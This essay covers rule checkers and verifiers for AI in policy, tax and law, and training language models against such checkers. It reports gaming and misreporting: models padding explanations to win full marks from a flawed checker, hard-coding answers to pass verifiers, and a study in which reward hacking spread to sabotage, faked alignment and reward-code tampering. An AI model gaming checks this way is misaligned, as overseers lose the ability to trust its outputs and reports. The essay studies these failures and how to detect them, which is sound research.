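Amazon says that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and it repeated the 99% figure in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure above 99% in An and colleagues' paper measures something else, which they call soundness: one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. Their main test produced these results:

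| | Correct answers | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 |

The tool wrongly approved ten answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, but a tool that approved nothing would score 100%. It approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Overall, 42% of its decisions were right.

An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can score better on soundness by withholding approval, and they report the other figures too. They argue that wrongly promising a customer a refund is much worse than sending a correct answer to a person for review. In a test on real company policies, chatbots used the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers, and the share that the tool approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. In the main test, a language model judging answers without a solver approved 55% of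 the correct ones but also made 49 wrong approvals. The more cautious solver-backed tool made ten, but it required many more reviews.

The main test used automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected. When people spent several hours correcting the translation of an airline's refund policy, wrong approvals fell from two to none in 62 decisions, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. They found, for example, that the translation had turned a rule and its exception into two unconditional rules that contradicted each other. The policy's first page denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later passage made an exception for passengers the airline had denied boarding.

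The solver can check only facts that the policy has a variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The tool might approve this if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is fake.

*LeanGuard* (2026) mentions, in reviewing earlier research, that some mistranslations also leave the verdict unchanged. If a model translated the park's "over 65" as "65 or over", a test with a 70-year-old visitor would still give the right answer, and only a test with a 65-year-old would reveal the mistake.

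An agent's actions are easier to check than its sentences, because an action such as refunding $40 to a gift card already reaches the software as structured data. *interwhen* (2026) turns a shop's policy into code, including a rule that refunds for cancelled orders must go to the original payment method. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions into formal rules, which a separate program enforces while the agent works. Amazon's tool, by contrast, only reports its findings, so customers who want to block bad answers have to add that step themselves.

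Applying formal rules to a document still requires interpreting its text. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks confidentiality agreements by having a language model answer narrow questions about each clause, such as how long the duty of secrecy lasts, and then applying the company's rules to the answers. If a verdict is wrong, a lawyer can see whether the model misread the contract or the rule was wrong.

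### Scores on tax and business policies

In mid-2025 Bock and colleagues gave language models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal tax returns. The best model got 32% of them entirely right. It got 81% of individual lines right, but one wrong line often caused errors in the rest of the return.

Newer models score higher on other tax tests. On Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64% on 193 private questions, at about $13 and 29 minutes per task. On Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), which tests answers to tax questions, the best score on 1 September was 80.38%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 32%, because the tasks and the marking differ. Tax Agent Bench uses a language model to mark each answer against a list of checks. An agent that passed eight out of ten equally weighted checks on every question would score 80% without getting any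 question fully right. Vals AI therefore also reports the share of questions on which an agent passed every check, which is closer to what a taxpayer needs.

Tests of language models also depend on encoded rules. To build a benchmark of 55 tax cases for 2025, Columbia DAPLab had a language model invent taxpayers, a rule system calculate their returns, and an accountant review those returns. The obvious design for a working product is to have the model collect the facts and the rule system do the calculation. The experiments in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* support this division of labour.

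Training a model on one field helps, but it doesn't remove the need for checks. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, compared their own small specialist model with general ones at sorting regulatory documents by topic. On money-laundering rules, the specialist beat the best general model by 16 percentage points, which they describe as a 38% relative gain. That implies scores of about 58% and 42%, so the specialist still made many mistakes in identifying which rules a document contained.

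The best-known tests for agents that have to follow a company's policy are τ-bench, which the software company Sierra published in 2024, and its successor, τ²-bench. An agent talks to a simulated customer and can change orders or bookings, and the test checks the result. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it attempted each shop task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. Later models do far better, but repeated success remains a demanding standard. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, succeeds eight times in a row only $0.9^8\approx 43\%$ of the time.

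An agent can also fail such a test by finding a workaround that the written policy allows. In November 2025 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.5 handled an airline customer whose basic economy ticket did not allow changes. The policy did allow upgrades, so the model upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. Each step complied with the policy, but the test counted this as a failure because the expected response was a refusal. The customer would be happy with the result, but the airline might regard it as a loophole, and the policy has no rule for deciding which view should count.

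### When the rule changes

A correctly encoded rule can become wrong overnight when the law changes. Most of the EU AI Act's obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date in Article 113 as 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so firms had six days to update a checker before the old date.

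A checker that kept the old date would have flagged a company with a hiring tool for breaking the law on 3 August, when the obligations did not yet apply. Switching off every AI Act rule until 2027 would also have been wrong, because the same amendment bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

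Replacing each old rule with the latest one doesn't solve the problem either, because old rules often still govern old cases. An Australian rule on how to count income for benefits stopped applying in December 2020. Two months later, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a tribunal ordered the government to recalculate debts because of how it had applied that rule. A system that had deleted the rule could not have done the calculation. Bock and colleagues found a model using a new figure too early. To calculate a health insurance credit on a 2024 tax return, it used the 2024 poverty threshold of $15,060, but the credit for 2024 depends on the 2023 threshold of $14,580.

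A checker therefore needs to store the period that each rule covers and choose the version that matches the facts of the case. Someone has to keep this record up to date, and *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) lists the need for expert maintenance among the limits of existing systems. Even so, changing a date in a checker is much easier than correcting thousands of ratings from people who preferred the old date because they hadn't heard about the amendment.

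### Which errors people would have caught

The errors in these systems had different causes, and different people were in a position to notice them.

| Error | Example | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | MiDAS counts an overpayment as fraud | Someone who compares the code with the law |
| Data | MiDAS cannot read a faxed form | The claimant who sent the form |
| Translation | "Over 65" becomes "65 or over" | A tester who tries age 65 |
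| Authority | Robodebt averages income without legislation | A lawyer, a tribunal or a court |
| Rule change | A checker keeps the AI Act's old date | Someone who follows amendments |

The usual kind of human feedback would have revealed few of these errors. A rater choosing between two Robodebt notices would not have seen the student's payslips, and might well have chosen the notice with the clearer layout.

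Expert reviewers can also miss the error if they accept the program's assumptions. In April 2017 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules and concluded that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". In Michigan, investigators took part in more than 22,000 of the fraud findings, and the final review still reversed 44% of those. The investigators may have helped, since 85% of the findings made by the computer alone were reversed, but they may also have been given the harder cases.

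The people who received the debts noticed the errors at once, because they knew when they had worked. Within months of Robodebt's full launch, newspapers were reporting obviously wrong debts, and a national welfare organisation had written to the minister blaming averaging. These complaints were a form of human feedback and were accurate, but the government defended the scheme for almost three more years. Better feedback would have made little difference while the people in charge refused to change the rule.

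People can also judge the rules themselves before a program applies them, but this is hard without help. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules about who can access a computer system. On the hardest part of the task, a precise summary in plain language raised their accuracy from 39% to 93%.

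Test cases are another way to collect such judgements. *SCOPE* (2026) has a language model repair an encoded policy using the examples the policy got wrong, without changing any verdict that was already right. Amazon's tool can now revise a policy until it passes tests the customer has written, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The revised policy will be only as good as those tests. The department that ran Robodebt would presumably have written tests in which averaging gave the right answer, but the student could have supplied one in which it didn't.

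## Training a model against a rule checker

The student's payslips would have exposed Robodebt's error, but nobody can write a test for every client in advance. The training premise is that a model can learn from cases a checker has scored and then follow the rule in cases nobody checked. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this for some checkers. Other checkers led to reward hacking, where the model's training score rose while the quality it was meant to measure stayed flat or fell.

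### Four places to put a rule

Suppose a shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method. A developer can put a rule like this into a system through its training data, its reward, limits on what the model can write, or a filter on finished answers.

| Where the rule enters | What the developer does | What this can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains the model on conversations that follow the rule | Refunds usually go to the right place |
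| Reward | Scores the model's own attempts and reinforces those that comply | The same, with practice on the model's own mistakes |
| Limits on generation | Removes "gift card" from the options the model can choose | No refund goes to a gift card |
| Filter on output | Blocks any refund that fails the check | No refund that the checker can recognise as wrong goes through |

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes imitating examples as a way to teach form and training against a program as a way to teach judgement. Both methods only change how likely the model is to comply. A limit on generation is stricter because it sets the probability of a forbidden option to zero and rescales the rest. If the model would refund to a gift card 70% of the time, refund to the original card 20% and ask the customer a question 10%, banning gift cards raises the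 other two to 67% and 33%. But the ban doesn't verify that the customer really cancelled the order.

A rule checker loses much of its value as a filter if the developer has also trained the model against it. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 10% of its answers and the checker misses one violation in 50. With the filter on, 0.2% of the model's answers break the rule and still reach customers. Training against the same checker discourages the violations it detects and may encourage the ones it misses. If the trained model breaks the rule in only 3% of its answers, but always in ways the checker misses, the filter stops none of them and 15 times as many violations reach customers.

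### How group-relative training works

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as a cheaper way to train. Older methods need a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each prompt. GRPO compares the model's answers with one another:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, for example eight.
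2. The checker gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The training software converts each score into an advantage, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

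With a checker that scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the advantages are:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean, so the model has no difference to learn from. The formula would divide zero by zero, so training software sets the advantage to zero or skips the step. The same happens when all eight fail. If a model passes 99% of the time, independently on each attempt, 92% of its groups provide no training signal.

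A checker for section 280A gives both the one-word reply "No" and the helpful Answer B a score of 1, so once the tax assistant always gets the deduction right, training against the checker can't make its advice any better. Some developers use dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers that all score the same with groups from other prompts, but this works only while some prompts still get mixed scores.

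The general level of the scores also doesn't affect the advantages. If a checker marks every answer in a group down by 0.3, the mean falls by 0.3 too and the advantages stay the same. A checker can therefore be much too harsh and still train a model well, as long as it ranks the answers correctly.

### Rewards from a knowledge graph

Some of the best evidence for training on a field's axioms comes from Princeton, where Belova and colleagues proposed building specialist models from knowledge graphs. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) describes a graph built from a single textbook. One language model extracted facts, such as that the substantia nigra produces dopamine, and two others had to agree on each fact. This check removed 1,843 of the first 8,000 facts. Software then proposed more facts, which went through the same check, bringing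 the graph to 19,755. A general model then turned paths through the graph into multiple-choice questions.

A 14-billion-parameter model first trained on worked answers to questions that linked one or two facts. It then practised on 5,000 two-fact questions with GRPO, earning 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer could also earn a bonus for mentioning the concepts on the path. Leaving aside a penalty for repetition, the bonus was

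$$\min(0.8\,c+0.3\,h,\ 0.8),$$

where $c$ is the share of the path's concepts that the reasoning mentions, and $h$ is 1 if it mentions at least two and 0 otherwise. On a path with four concepts, mentioning two earns 0.7 and mentioning three earns the full 0.8.

On questions that linked three to five facts, the model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.3% after training on the worked answers, and then to 89.5% after training with the reward, compared with 84.8% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The worked answers accounted for 9.2 of the 11.4 points gained and the reward for only 2.2. The reward helped most on the five-fact questions, where it added 3.2 points, although the model had never trained on chains that long.

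The test questions came from the same graph as the training questions, and the training set included a question for every fact in the graph's original version. The test therefore measured whether the model could combine facts it had already been taught. Gemini had not been trained on questions from the graph. A mistake in the graph would appear in both training and testing, so learning the mistake would raise the score. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that they have not tested open-ended questions or knowledge from outside the textbook.

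Kansal and Jha (2026) examined this overlap more closely in an earlier experiment, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a medical graph. It scored 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for a model trained on worked answers to all the same questions. Only 1% of the test questions shared a chain of three facts with a training question, and accuracy on those was 78.4%, lower than the 82.0% on questions that shared no facts with training, so the model had evidently not just memorised chains. But both sets of questions came from the same graph, and doctors' own questions might be quite different.

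The graph's contribution to the gain is less clear. In tests on a smaller model, training on worked answers alone gave 70.86% accuracy. Adding a reward that mainly punished wrong answers raised this to 79.54%, adding a reward for mentioning path concepts instead raised it to 79.29%, and adding both raised it to 82.20%. Either reward alone therefore produced most of the improvement, and adding the path reward to the answer reward gained only 2.7 points. When Kansal and Jha combined the path reward with three others, one of which partly counted words such as "therefore" and numbered lists, accuracy fell to 55.21%.

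The path score is also a weak test of reasoning, because it counts the concepts a model mentions without checking what the model says about them. "Dopamine inhibits the striatum" and "dopamine does not inhibit the striatum" earn the same bonus. In one sample answer that Kansal and Jha reproduce, the model picks the right option but describes a 17-year-old patient as "not yet of childbearing age", an error that would not lower the score. So far the reward has mostly consisted of a right answer and matching words, although Belova and colleagues called this kind of training a move to "axiomatic correctness".

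### Access policies with a known right answer

To test whether a checker misleads a model, researchers need a reliable measure of quality independent of the checker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) created one for access policies, the rules that decide whether an AI agent may, for example, send an email or read a file. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contained passwords. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to compute the policy's decision in every case.

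The program can also work out the true reasons for a decision. Suppose a policy blocks an email if an intern sends it to an outside address and allows everything else. If an intern sends passwords to an outside address, the facts that the sender is an intern and the address is outside guarantee the block. The passwords made no difference, so an explanation that cites them is partly wrong.

The researchers gave a 4-billion-parameter model the policy, a request and the decision, and asked it to explain the decision in a few sentences. The true score combined precision $P$, the share of cited facts that mattered, with recall $R$, the share of a complete reason that the explanation cited:

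$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They then made seven kinds of flawed checker and trained a copy of the model against each for 150 steps. The exact program scored every explanation too, but its scores did not affect the training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. The table shows the results, with two figures where there were two runs. The "wrong ranking" column gives the probability that the checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher, so 0.50 is chance.

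| Checker | Wrong ranking | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited facts guarantee the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only how much of a complete reason is there | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some related facts | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
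| Has one rule missing | 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited facts | 0.09 | 0.865 |

The third checker produced the clearest reward hacking. By the end of one run, it gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary facts. In one late example, it cited eight facts when only three mattered, for a precision of 0.375 and a true score of 0.55. The checker gave this explanation full marks because the eight facts included the three necessary ones and so still guaranteed the decision. The explanations became shorter as the padding increased, so monitoring their length would not have revealed it.

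The checker that tested only the decision quickly stopped providing much training signal, because the prompt already contained the decision and nearly every explanation passed. Of the 150 steps, 137 produced no signal. The small drop to 0.714 is within the margin of error. But in a later run on different software, training against the same kind of checker ended with explanations about as bad as those from the padding run, and the checker still gave them nearly full marks.

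How good these checkers were depended on whether they ranked better explanations above worse ones, not on how formal they were. A program can calculate exactly whether a set of facts guarantees a decision, but training on that calculation made the explanations worse. The checker that relied on a language model's reading did about as well as the exact program, though this result comes from a single run.

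A missing rule did no measurable harm, even though deleting the most important rule in one policy changed 10.11% of all decisions. This is probably because a checker that wrongly expects "allowed" marks down every explanation that correctly reports "blocked", so the comparisons within the group barely change. It would be dangerous to apply this result more widely, because the model saw the current policy and only had to explain the policy's decision. If the model had to make the decision itself, the same checker would teach it the wrong answer in the affected cases.

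Arunkumar and colleagues also found that optimistic checkers, which on average score explanations above their true merit, did more damage than harsh ones that made ranking errors equally often. An optimistic checker rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes training. For optimistic checkers, the loss in true score compared with exact training was roughly

$$\text{loss}\approx 1.81\times s\times u,$$

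where $s$ is the rate of wrong rankings on the training policies and $u$ is the share of steps that gave any signal. For the first padding run this gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547\approx0.21$, and the actual loss was 0.20. For harsh checkers the multiplier was 0.77. But the researchers had fitted the formula to these same runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, optimistic checkers were still worse, but the padding checker's losses were only 0.02 to 0.10. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

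The exact score is also open to dispute because, although a program computes it, people choose how heavily it penalizes padding. If three of a request's four facts matter, an explanation that cites all four scores 0.86, while one that cites only two of the three relevant facts scores 0.80. On real public policies that the models had not trained on, the padding model had the highest combined score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models with exact training, although the differences were within the margin of error.

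The study covered one narrow task, and no model in it had more than about 4 billion parameters. Its exact measurements depend on policies having a limited number of possible cases. A tax firm couldn't list every possible client, so it couldn't measure the gap between its checker and good advice as precisely. It could still have experts write pairs of better and worse answers and count how often the checker scores the worse one higher.

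### Which checker errors do the most damage

Suppose a model initially gives a right answer 20% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer 70% of the time. With a drift penalty of $\beta=0.2$, the exact solution raises right answers to 66% and accepted wrong answers to 33%. The checker scores both the same, so their ratio stays at two to one, but the model now gives accepted wrong answers more than three times as often.

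Training against a rule checker can change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted error. When all 64 had the same error, the share ended at 16%, although the checker made just as many mistakes. That rise is within the margin of error, but with a larger training step the share rose by 60 percentage points.

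The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when a checker rejects an error on one problem, the model becomes less likely to make that error on others. Training doesn't correct an error that is accepted on every problem. Li and colleagues found that two repairs could remove the same number of errors from a checker but produce models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. By analogy, the effect of a typo in the rule for one rare tax deduction might fade during training, whereas a shortcut like income averaging, which the Robodebt program accepted for everyone, would probably become the model's standard method.

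A checker's errors are generally worse when they follow a pattern than when they are random. If a checker randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, right answers still earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so training moves in the right direction. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random errors in checking sums slowed training but made little difference to the final accuracy. A checker that rejected right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

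Training suffered lasting harm when the checker accepted wrong answers in a consistent pattern. When it accepted near misses, almost every answer soon passed and learning stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with more errors only stalled progress.

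The random misreadings in the access-policy study did more harm because they affected individual facts. If an explanation has ten facts and the checker has a 15% chance of misreading each, it reads all of them correctly in only $0.85^{10}\approx20\%$ of explanations. Mistakes in encoding a rule are rarely random. The ten-day threshold for a home office wrongly fails the same kind of client every time, and a checker with no test for relatives consistently passes clients who should fail.

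A checker can also apply its test without error when the test doesn't fully measure what the task asks for. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find general rules such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained against checkers, including GPT-5, often listed each train's direction instead, and these answers passed because the checker tested them only on the trains supplied. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not been trained this way, didn't do this, though they also differ from GPT-5 in other ways.

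*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes medical question-answering models that simply stated an answer in the space reserved for reasoning. Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for text there that resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is". The penalty reduced this behaviour, but a model could still pass by giving reasons that don't support its answer.

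### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that monitoring training and stepping in when something looks wrong can't work if the monitor has only the checker's verdicts to go on. The checker could give the same scores in a world where every answer it accepts is right and in a world where some of them are wrong. Training would then proceed identically in both worlds and leave the same records, so no monitor could use those records to tell which world it was in.

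They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker used in training looked only at the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the others wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The same checker, used as an output filter, would have let almost all of the wrong answers through.

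When the researchers also used the true verdict on every accepted answer to steer the model away from errors, 97.2% of its answers were correct. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. The audits cost nothing in this experiment because the researchers already knew the right answers. A tax firm would have to pay accountants, which brings human feedback back into training, although the accountants would only have to judge whether an answer is correct. If the firm sampled eight answers to each of 5,000 questions and its checker accepted them all, auditing a quarter would take 10,000 judgements. That would cost about $160,000 at the rate in *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers' time cost roughly $16 per judgement. Fewer audits might be enough, especially if the firm chose them well.

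Developers can find some of the checker's errors with less effort before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many unusual or faulty outputs to see which it wrongly accepts. For example, a checker might treat a program's printed output as evidence that the program works. Fonseca and colleagues broke verified software on purpose in a similar way, and both methods work only if someone knows that the outputs are faulty.

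A model told to write an email with three bullet points can satisfy a rule checker with three meaningless ones. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier work dealt with such cases by adding a learned preference model or asking a language model whether the answer met the user's intent. Both methods slow training and use more memory, and with either one, the rule is no longer the only standard the model trains on.

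### Comparison with learned reward models

Reward models that learn from human judgements have the same basic problem. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it by letting one large reward model stand in for human judges and training smaller reward models on its verdicts. When they used a smaller model to pick the best of many answers, the large model's score first rose and then fell. It roughly followed

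$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With $a=1$ and $b=0.1$, quality peaks at 2.5 when $d=5$ and is back where it started when $d=10$.

A developer can reduce this damage by stopping early or using a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, since a learned reward model is most reliable near the answers it trained on. With a rule checker, staying close to the starting model protects less reliably, because that model may already give some of the wrong answers the checker accepts. However, a pass-or-fail score stops driving changes to the model once every answer passes, whereas a learned reward model nearly always scores one answer slightly higher than another.

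Language models used as checkers have some of the weaknesses of learned reward models. Egashira and colleagues cite a study of mathematics checkers in which language models judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than rule-based programs did. But the language models were easier to exploit, so training against them gave worse results. The language model in the access-policy study did well, but it had the much narrower job of identifying which facts an explanation cited.

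Once someone has found the exploit, a rule checker is easier to repair than a learned reward model. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward that would otherwise encourage padding, and a programmer could do that in an afternoon. Correcting the same flaw in a learned reward model might require thousands of new comparisons between padded and unpadded answers. Either way, the developer would then have to retrain the specialist model, because fixing the reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned.

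### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to exploit its checker may also misbehave in other ways. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues found that models rewarded for flattery and other easy exploits occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code when it worked as an agent.

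After standard safety training based on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour depends not only on the score the model receives but also on whether it has learned to treat cheating as wrongdoing.

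It is unclear how far this applies to specialist models. The researchers had told the model about the cheats beforehand, and faking a test result is more obviously dishonest than citing too many facts. The padding in the access-policy study carried over to real policies, but Arunkumar and colleagues did not look for sabotage or deception. A tax model that learns to omit awkward questions because they lower its score might fall anywhere between these cases.

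The possibility is still a problem for anyone who wants to judge a tax model only by whether its returns are lawful. If exploiting the tax checker also made the model more willing to mislead a client or tamper with the firm's records, every return could pass while the firm's other work suffered. To detect this, the firm would have to test the model on tasks unrelated to tax law, using standards that aren't in the tax code.

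## When axioms and preferences conflict

Even a tax model that never exploits its checker will sometimes give a lawful answer its client dislikes, or refuse to give an answer the client wants. The authority premise is the claim that the axioms should take precedence over people's preferences whenever the two conflict. To test this premise fairly, we can assume the checker always applies the rules correctly, so that any remaining conflict is between the rules and people's preferences.

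People can object to something the axioms permit, want something the axioms forbid, or rank two permitted options differently from the field's own measures. The case for following the axioms over people's preferences is strong only when the axioms forbid something, and even then there are exceptions.

### Correct proofs that mathematicians did not want

Axioms settle more in mathematics than in any other field, because a program can confirm that a proof is correct whatever anyone thinks of it. Yet in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to what AI companies were doing with correct proofs. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that language models can now solve major open problems but describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

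The proxy used to work because people could rarely solve a famous problem without a new idea. Other mathematicians then studied the idea and simplified it through years of talks and discussions, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without any of this. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work behind them.

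Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described theorem proving as the exception in which the training signal matches the desired outcome. The two match if the desired outcome is a valid proof of a stated theorem, but the medallists want something else from mathematics.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. An AI system's proof may take many mathematicians to interpret, but so have some human proofs. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist,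 published his own reasons for not signing.

Nguyen may be right that understanding will catch up, but a correct proof still wouldn't be the same thing as an understood one. The proof checker should determine whether a proof is correct, since no number of signatures can repair a wrong one. But people's preferences have to determine which problems to attack, how to write up a solution and when to announce it, though it is less obvious whose preferences should count. For example, an engineer who only needs to know whether a statement is true may welcome a proof that ruins a student's thesis.

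A developer could write rules for some of what the medallists want, such as citing earlier work. But nobody has a set procedure for deciding whether a student would learn anything from a proof.

### Rolling through stop signs

Many drivers roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction looks empty, and Tesla programmed some of its cars to do the same. From October 2020, its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software could take a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Hill (2022) reports that seven conditions had to hold first, including that the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* points out that the behaviour was intentional, but it violates most state laws, according to Motor Authority.

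In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A software update disabled the function that prompted the recall. Tesla had received no reports of crashes or injuries from that function.

The law requiring a full stop should take priority here, even though many drivers would choose to roll through. Rolling saves the driver a few seconds but mainly puts other people at risk. Tesla could have argued that its cars rolled only when the junction was clear, which many human drivers can't promise, but the sensors can miss a cyclist, and a driver can't accept that danger on the cyclist's behalf. A full stop gives the sensors and the cyclist more time. Software also repeats the same choice at every suitable junction, in thousands of cars.

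Their preference is still a reason to reconsider the law. In 1982 Idaho began letting cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs, and several other states have since adopted similar rules. People could debate the change beforehand and measure its effects afterwards. Pedestrians had no such chance to discuss a setting in Tesla's software.

The cars still broke traffic laws after the function was disabled. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software. Fortune (2023) reports that the cars didn't always follow speed limits, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to come to a complete stop.

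Customers' wishes and the traffic code came into conflict again in October 2025, when Tesla released a driving profile called Mad Max that drove faster and changed lanes more often than its Hurry profile. Some owners soon reported that it exceeded speed limits, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information. The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Tesla's driving software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Hardly any customer wants a car that runs red lights, so that would be a fault under both human feedback and the traffic code. But many customers like speeding, so a company that trained only on their ratings would probably end up with cars that speed more.

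The law's authority still has limits, as Kolt and colleagues' example of a driver speeding to a hospital illustrates.

### Two lawful tax returns

Suppose one spouse in a married couple in the United States earns a $100,000 salary and the other runs a business that reports no profit. For 2024, they would owe about $8,000 in federal income tax if they filed jointly and about $13,800 if they filed separately, assuming standard deductions and no credits. Tax software that ranks lawful returns by tax due would recommend the joint return.

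But spouses who file jointly are generally each liable for the whole bill, including tax on income the other hid. If the salaried spouse suspects that the business has unreported sales, paying an extra $5,800 to file separately may make sense. The tax code allows both returns without ranking them, so the software's ranking comes from its assumption that everyone wants to pay as little tax as possible.

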